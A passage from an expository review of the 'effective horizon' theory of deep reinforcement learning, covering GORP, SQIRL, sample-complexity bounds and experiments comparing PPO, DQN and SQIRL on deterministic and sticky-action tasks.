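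Longer versions of the same game can also have very different bounds. The table shows this for Freeway, along with how many crossings PPO and DQN had learned to make by the end of training.

| Steps in the episode | Bound on steps of experience | DQN finds the optimum after | Best possible score | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 185,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | not within 5 million | 13 | 12 | 12 |
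| 200 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 2.9 million | 25 | 24 | 25 |

The jump at 100 steps occurs because the policy must be exactly optimal. By the paper's calculation, the agent would have to look 39 steps ahead to be sure of the thirteenth crossing. PPO and DQN both make twelve crossings but count as failures, as they do in the 200-step version of Breakout, where they score 14 out of a possible 60. The effective horizon can't distinguish a near miss from a poor policy. A definition based on policies within ε of the optimum would be more informative for most practical purposes.

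### What GORP cannot reuse

GORP learns a separate action for every step and never applies what it learned at one step to another. A neural network can transfer what it learned between steps, because similar screens produce similar outputs. In a 30-step version of Pong, the bound is about 5 billion training steps and GORP took 84 million, but PPO needed 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks had to learn how to hit the ball only once and then used the skill in every rally.

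GORP also doesn't detect when two sequences of actions lead to the same state. One of the MiniGrid mazes has only 85 states and six actions, so R-MAX would solve it in at most 51,000 steps. GORP did not solve it in 100 million steps, and its bound is 2.5 billion. PPO took 542,000 steps, which is much closer to the R-MAX bound. For tasks like this, the number of states predicts how many steps PPO needs better than GORP's bound does.

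Both examples make the tasks look harder than they are for a neural network. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* acknowledges that the effective horizon can't describe generalization, but argues that it still predicts performance well. It uses deterministic tasks partly to avoid this issue, since an agent with a fixed start needs only a list of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw et al., 2023) later extended the theory to random outcomes and to function classes such as neural networks.

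### From GORP to the algorithms people use

The effective horizon is defined by how many samples GORP needs, so its relevance to PPO and DQN requires a separate argument. Laidlaw and colleagues support that relevance with the correlations and with two algorithms that are closer to the ones people use.

PG-GORP resembles PPO. For each timestep, it plays m episodes with its current policy, estimates how the expected reward would change if it raised the probability of each action, and then puts all the probability on the action with the largest estimate. FQI-GORP resembles DQN. It fits a Q-function to the observed returns by least squares, then works backwards through k steps by fitting each Q-value to the reward plus the best value in the next state.

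Both have guarantees close to the gap-based bound for GORP, although the one for PG-GORP covers only 1-QVI-solvable tasks. If the starting policy isn't uniformly random, the guarantees weaken as its least likely action becomes rarer. With four actions, a policy that takes one of them only 1% of the time multiplies the bound for PG-GORP by 25. The PPO training that produced the starting policies for the experiments therefore included a bonus for keeping every action reasonably likely.

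These results bring the theory closer to PPO and DQN, but both new algorithms still settle on the first action before moving on to the second, while PPO and DQN update their behavior at all steps simultaneously. PPO and DQN also explore with a policy that improves during training, so they can reach states that random play would almost never find. No theorem in the paper bounds the sample complexity of PPO or DQN.

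The effective horizon is also difficult to compute in advance, because the calculation uses the complete table of the task. Anyone who has that table can compute the optimal policy without training an agent. For a new task, running GORP is a more practical test, since its results on BRIDGE correlated with PPO's almost as well as the bound did. The effective horizon is more useful for explaining afterward why random exploration was enough in one deterministic task but not in another.

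## Carrying the explanation to stochastic tasks with neural networks

GORP works only in deterministic tasks, and it can't generalize between states as the neural networks in PPO and DQN do. In a second paper, Laidlaw and colleagues address both limitations with SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). Like GORP, it explores by acting randomly and looks only a few steps ahead.

### Three places where GORP needs determinism

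Suppose again that the left door in the hall of the three-room house leads to the red or the blue room with equal probability. An agent that checks which room it is in can then earn 0.8 on average.

GORP can't find this policy, because its output is a fixed list of actions. When GORP looks one step ahead, random play earns 0.4 on average after going left and 0.3 after going right, so GORP fixes "left" as the first action. It then has to use the same second action in both rooms, and left is the better choice. The resulting list, "left, left", earns 0.5, while the best list, "right, right", earns 0.6.

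GORP has another problem when it looks two steps ahead. It compares complete lists of actions and picks "right, right". It values the left door at 0.5, the average reward of the best list that starts there, but the door is worth 0.8 to an agent that can choose its second action after seeing the room. GORP averages the rewards for each list and then takes the maximum, whereas the Bellman equation takes the maximum in each next state and then averages. The two results are equal when transitions are deterministic, because there is only one next state to average over.

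GORP also has to return to the same state many times to average the rewards that follow, but replaying its earlier actions no longer guarantees that it will.

### SQIRL, step by step

SQIRL replaces averages with regression, which fits a function that predicts the average outcome from the state and action. It has the same two settings as GORP, the number of lookahead steps k and a number of episodes m. For each step i of the episode, from the first to the last, it does the following:

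1. The agent plays m episodes. It follows the policy it has already fixed for steps 1 to i − 1 and acts at random from step i onwards.
2. It fits a function to the total reward from step i + k − 1 to the end of each episode. This estimates Q¹, the Q-function of the random policy.
3. It works backwards to step i. At each step, it fits a new function to the reward plus the highest value that the previous function gives to any action in the next state. This is called fitted Q-iteration.
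4. It fixes the policy for step i, which is to take the action with the highest fitted value in whatever state it meets.

If k = 1, there is nothing to do in the third item. Near the end of the episode, the lookahead stops at the last step.

In the house with the random door and k = 2, the agent first learns the reward for each action in each colored room. It then fits a value for each action in the hall. Episodes that began with "left" have a target of 1 if they reached the red room and 0.6 if they reached the blue one, so the fitted value is about 0.8. The target for "right" is always 0.6. The agent therefore fixes "left" for the hall, and in the second round it fixes a separate action for each room.

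The regression solves all three problems. It averages over next states after the agent has chosen the best action in each, gives a policy instead of a list, and can combine information from similar states even if no state repeats.

Fixing the policy one step at a time also simplifies the analysis. All m episodes in a round come from the same distribution, as in ordinary supervised learning. In PPO and DQN, each update changes the policy that collects the data for the next update. This feedback is a major reason these algorithms are hard to analyze.

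### Whether random play is still a good guide

SQIRL can succeed only if a few steps of lookahead followed by random play identify the best action, which the previous section called k-QVI-solvability. Some deterministic tasks, such as the goal MDPs in BRIDGE, have this property automatically. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for math problems given to language models, where the transitions form a deterministic tree and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. In all these tasks, a perfect agent is certain to succeed from any state where random play has a chance of success.

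This argument fails when transitions are random. Suppose pressing one button wins with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does afterwards, and pressing another opens a panel of ten switches, only one of which wins. Random play wins 30% of the time after the first button and 10% after the second, so an agent guided by random play presses the first, even though an agent that knows the right switch would always win with the second. The first button couldn't exist in a deterministic task, because if random play sometimes wins after an action there, some sequence of later actions always wins.

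(He and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method for language models. On three competition math tests, it solved 8.2 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than existing methods. But it starts from a pretrained model and ties its value estimates to that model's weights. Truly random tokens would almost never form a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't test random play in the literal sense.)

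Whether random play is a good guide in stochastic tasks is therefore an empirical question. Laidlaw and colleagues made sticky-action versions of all 155 BRIDGE tasks, again with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieves at least 95% of the optimal return, with both returns measured from the lowest possible return. Looking two to five steps ahead is enough in many of the others. For the deterministic versions they had required exact optimality, a stricter standard that two thirds of the tasks met with k = 1.

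### The stochastic effective horizon

The original effective horizon depends on how many continuations GORP needs, so it has no meaning where GORP fails. The new definition uses only the MDP. Let Qᵏ be as before, except that value iteration now averages over the possible next states, and let Δₖ be the smallest difference in any state, at any step, between the highest value of Qᵏ and the next-highest. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the stochastic effective horizon is

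Ē = the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δₖ²),

taken over all k for which the MDP is k-QVI-solvable. The second term measures how precisely the agent has to estimate Qᵏ. Written as a number of samples, A^Ē is Aᵏ/Δₖ².

For the house with the random door, one step of lookahead gives the hall's doors values of 0.4 and 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is the smallest in the house, so Aᵏ/Δₖ² is 2 × 100 = 200. With two steps, the values are 0.8 and 0.6, which differ by 0.2, so the expression is 4 × 25 = 100. Ē uses the smaller result, so it is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, even though an episode lasts only two steps.

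Ē is a conservative measure. For the original, deterministic house it is 4.6, while the earlier effective horizon is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that Ē is an upper bound on the earlier measure, up to a small logarithmic term. Ē can be much too high because Δₖ covers every state, including those that a good policy never visits. A single near-tie in one of those states is enough to make Ē very large.

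### What the regression has to achieve

The guarantee for SQIRL holds for any regression method that meets two conditions. Both concern only the average error over states and actions like those in the training data. With high probability, m samples must give

- (error of Q̂¹)² ≤ about F · log m / m
- error of Q̂ⁱ ≤ α · (error of the next step's values) + about √(G · log m / m),

where "error" means the root-mean-square error, and i runs from 2 to k. F and G measure how much data the method needs, and α limits how much an error can grow when the agent works back by one step.

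These conditions are much weaker than those optimistic exploration requires. An optimistic agent must bound the error of its estimates in states unlike any it has seen, which is hard to do with a neural network. SQIRL needs accurate predictions only on inputs similar to its training data, where neural networks usually do well.

For linear MDPs with d features, α is 1, and F and G are about d. More generally, let d be the pseudo-dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. If the class contains Q¹ to Qᵏ, F is again about d, but α can be larger than 2 because fitted Q-iteration fits a slightly wrong target, which the class may not contain. The fit can then add an error about as large as the target's own. Laidlaw and colleagues use α = √5, so the squared error can grow fivefold with each step back. With k = 5, it can grow by a factor of 625 over four steps.

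If value iteration never led outside the class, a condition much like Bellman completeness, α would return to 1. Without this condition, SQIRL limits the growth of errors by passing them back through only k − 1 steps, whereas the least-squares method in the section on noisy rewards passes its errors back through all H steps.

### What randomness adds to the bound

Up to logarithmic factors, SQIRL finds a policy within ε of optimal after at most

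k · H³ · α^(2(k−1)) · A^(Ēₖ) · D / ε steps,

where Ēₖ is k + log_A(1/Δₖ²) for the chosen k, and D is F + G. The proof follows an error through the algorithm:

1. The first fit has a mean squared error of about D/m.
2. Taking the highest value in the next state can multiply this error by A, because random play tries each action only 1/A of the time and a large error in one action hardly shows in the average. The fit for the step before can multiply it by α². After k − 1 steps back, it is at most about α^(2(k−1)) · A^(k−1) · D/m.
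3. The agent picks a wrong action only if some estimate is off by at least Δₖ/2. The probability of this is at most 4A/Δₖ² times the mean squared error.
4. If this probability is at most ε/H at every step, an episode contains a mistake with probability at most ε. Since the total reward is at most 1, the policy loses at most ε on average.

Solving for m gives a value proportional to H/ε. SQIRL runs m episodes of H steps in each of H rounds, so its total number of steps scales with H³.

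For deterministic tasks, the corresponding bound for GORP is about k · H² · A^(Ēₖ). If α is 1 and D is about d, the bound for SQIRL is larger by a factor of Hd/ε, which is 100,000 for H = 50, d = 100 and ε = 0.05. The factor d arises because the agent has to learn a function that covers many states. This function can be right in most states and still wrong in a few, so its mistakes have to be rare, which adds the factor H/ε.

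The bound has 1/Δₖ² inside A^(Ēₖ) in place of the 1/ε² familiar from coin flips. The bound for GORP contains the same term, because judging actions by random play requires averaging even in a deterministic game. This is an attractive explanation of why PPO doesn't collapse when a game becomes random, since PPO couldn't learn from a single visit even when the game was deterministic.

The bound is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for a linear Q*, because those problems have either exponentially many actions or exponentially small gaps at the last step. For small tables, the bound doesn't improve on those of strategic methods. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.05, the strategic methods that Laidlaw and colleagues cite need about 1.6 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, while SQIRL needs at least 32 million. But SQIRL's bound also covers functions for which strategic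 methods have no comparable guarantee.

Neural networks are among these functions, but the resulting bounds are far too large to explain practical results. For a network with n weights and ℓ layers, d is of order nℓ·log n, or about 70 million for a million weights in five layers. With H = 50, k = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps before including the factor A^(Ēₖ). Real networks generalize much better than their number of weights suggests. The regression conditions allow for this, since F and G can be small for other reasons, but then the theory assumes good generalization rather than explaining it.

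### The sticky-action experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ran SQIRL itself, with a neural network for the regression, and compared it with PPO, DQN and GORP on the 155 sticky-action tasks. Each algorithm had five million steps. Every 10,000 steps, they tested its current policy for 100 episodes and counted the task as solved once the average return reached the true optimum. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26.

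The results for individual tasks show how far the successes overlap:

| Deep RL algorithms that solve the task | Tasks | Also solved by SQIRL |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and DQN | 67 | 57 (85%) |
| PPO only | 29 | 10 |
| DQN only | 9 | 2 |
| neither | 50 | 0 |

SQIRL and PPO both succeed or both fail in 80% of the tasks. The figure is 83% for SQIRL and DQN, and 75% for PPO and DQN. By this measure, SQIRL resembles PPO and DQN slightly more than they resemble each other.

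The same is true of the number of steps they need. The next table compares each pair of algorithms on the tasks both solved. The ratio is the first algorithm's typical number of steps divided by the second's.

| Pair | Tasks | Rank correlation | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIRL and PPO | 67 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| SQIRL and DQN | 59 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| PPO and DQN | 67 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The test for a solved task is slightly too easy to pass, because a run includes 500 evaluations and a policy slightly below the optimum can pass one of them by luck. In the 20-step version of Breakout, for example, SQIRL's best average was 2.02, although no policy has a true average above 1.93. All four algorithms were tested this way, so the problem affects the totals more than the comparison.

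Laidlaw and colleagues also tested six full-length Atari games with sticky actions, for ten million steps each. SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three games and lower than both in two, while GORP did poorly. SQIRL played ten episodes per round in five of the games. If an episode lasts 2,000 steps, ten million steps are enough for 500 rounds, which fix the policy for only the first quarter of the episode. After that point, the network can play well only by reusing what it learned earlier, which the theory does not describe.

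### Tuning and missed tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL much more than PPO and DQN. For each task, they tried every k from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest m that solved it. The reported number of steps is for the best setting and excludes the steps used in the search. For PPO and DQN, they tried two values of one setting each. They don't present SQIRL as a practical algorithm, and the smallest sufficient m is a sensible measure of difficulty. But SQIRL's results don't predict how long training will take, because finding that m requires solving the task first.

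The version used in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It uses one network for all steps and trains on a store of the latest million transitions. Because these transitions come from different rounds, the samples in a fit no longer come from the single distribution that the proof requires.

The tasks SQIRL fails to solve are often longer versions of ones it solves. PPO solves all eight versions of Breakout, which range from 10 to 200 steps, while SQIRL solves only those with up to 30. In Freeway, SQIRL again solves versions with up to 30 steps, while PPO solves those with up to 50 and DQN those with up to 70. One likely reason is that SQIRL divides its experience among H rounds of H-step episodes. Five million steps allow 50,000 episodes per round if H = 10, but only 125 if H = 200.

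Some of these failures are small, as in the 50-step Freeway, where SQIRL averages 5.67 crossings and the optimum is 5.75. Others are much larger. In one level of the Procgen game Heist, PPO and DQN reach the optimum of about 9.4, while SQIRL scores 0. In an empty 16-by-16 MiniGrid room, PPO always reaches the goal, while SQIRL reaches it in 10% of test episodes. PPO's exploration improves during training, which may help in such cases. PPO solves 29 tasks that SQIRL doesn't, which limits how much of PPO's success this theory can explain.

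### One kind of noise

The randomness in all of these tasks comes from sticky actions, which delay the agent's choices but don't add new events, such as an enemy that appears at random. *STORI* (2025) builds several types of randomness into Atari games, including Breakout and Gopher, and lets the experimenter control each one. Testing SQIRL on such games would show whether the results hold for other types of randomness.

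Sticky actions can also make a task easier, because an agent that repeats its actions travels further than one that changes direction at every step. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb a hill. *StaQ* (2025) reports that its algorithm almost always failed on this task, and that adding sticky actions to its exploration fixed the problem.

Noise can also prevent any agent from carrying out the most difficult plans. In deterministic 200-step Breakout, the best possible score is 60, and PPO reached 14. With sticky actions, the best possible average is 3.08, and PPO reached it. An Atari action in BRIDGE lasts half a second, so an unwanted repetition is a much larger disturbance than in the usual setup, where it lasts one frame. This may partly explain why PPO solved about as many sticky-action tasks (96) as deterministic ones (95). DQN solved fewer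 with sticky actions, 76 compared with 117. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the deterministic tasks required an exactly optimal policy.

### Does a correlation show a common cause?

When SQIRL solves a task, it gives direct evidence that random play and a few steps of lookahead are enough to solve it, but doesn't show that PPO succeeds for the same reason. The three algorithms use similar convolutional networks on the same inputs, so a game whose images are hard to interpret would slow all of them down. Long episodes and rare rewards would too. Any of these could produce a high correlation between algorithms that explore and learn in different ways.

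Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, tested the role of the input directly. They trained DQN on many variants of four games, once with images and once with a list of numbers describing the state. They tried to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon, the suboptimality gaps and the diameter. A single linear model for all tasks explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained 30% for images and 60% for lists of numbers. In Freeway, the type of input was the only significant predictor. They conclude that the difficulty of learning from the input often matters more than the structure of the MDP.

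The 9% figure is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because the single model already included a term for the type of input. That term could not help much, because DQN had more regret with images than with numbers in simple grids but less in Freeway and Breakout. The study also covers only four kinds of game, and it measures regret over a fixed number of steps, not the time needed to find an optimal policy.

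Still, the comparison shows a limit of the effective horizon, since a game has the same Ē whether the agent sees images or numbers. In the bound for SQIRL, the input affects only the regression terms, α and D. The results of Conserva and colleagues are therefore compatible with the bound, but not with using the effective horizon alone to compare tasks with different kinds of input. And since no one can yet calculate D for a given network and game, a failure of SQIRL could always be due to either the effective horizon or the regression. A sharper test would change the input while keeping the MDP fixed, and check whether SQIRL, PPO and DQN all slow down by a similar amount.

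There has been little other work on the question. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, finds "little, if any, work" that connects theoretically sound exploration with the heuristics of deep reinforcement learning. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) is one attempt. It studies policies that imitate the successful episodes of an earlier policy. Suppose a risky trail leads to a fork where one branch wins and the other loses, while a safe trail wins with probability 3/4 whatever the agent does. If the earlier policy acts at random, 60% of its successful episodes take the safe trail, so the imitator prefers that trail. It doesn't account for the fact that it would choose correctly at the fork.

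Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence, and suggest that deep learning algorithms behave roughly like such imitators. That would explain why the algorithms do well when the action valued highest under random play is the best one. In 140 small random MDPs, incoherence had a correlation of 0.40 with how often the action valued highest under the random policy was wrong, and 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon. These correlations are too weak to settle the matter. In deterministic tasks, repeatedly retraining the imitator on its own episodes removes the incoherence and leads to an optimal policy, provided that every action starts with a nonzero probability. For random transitions, Karwowski and Douglas say their understanding is limited to negative results, although the algorithms still seem to work well in practice.
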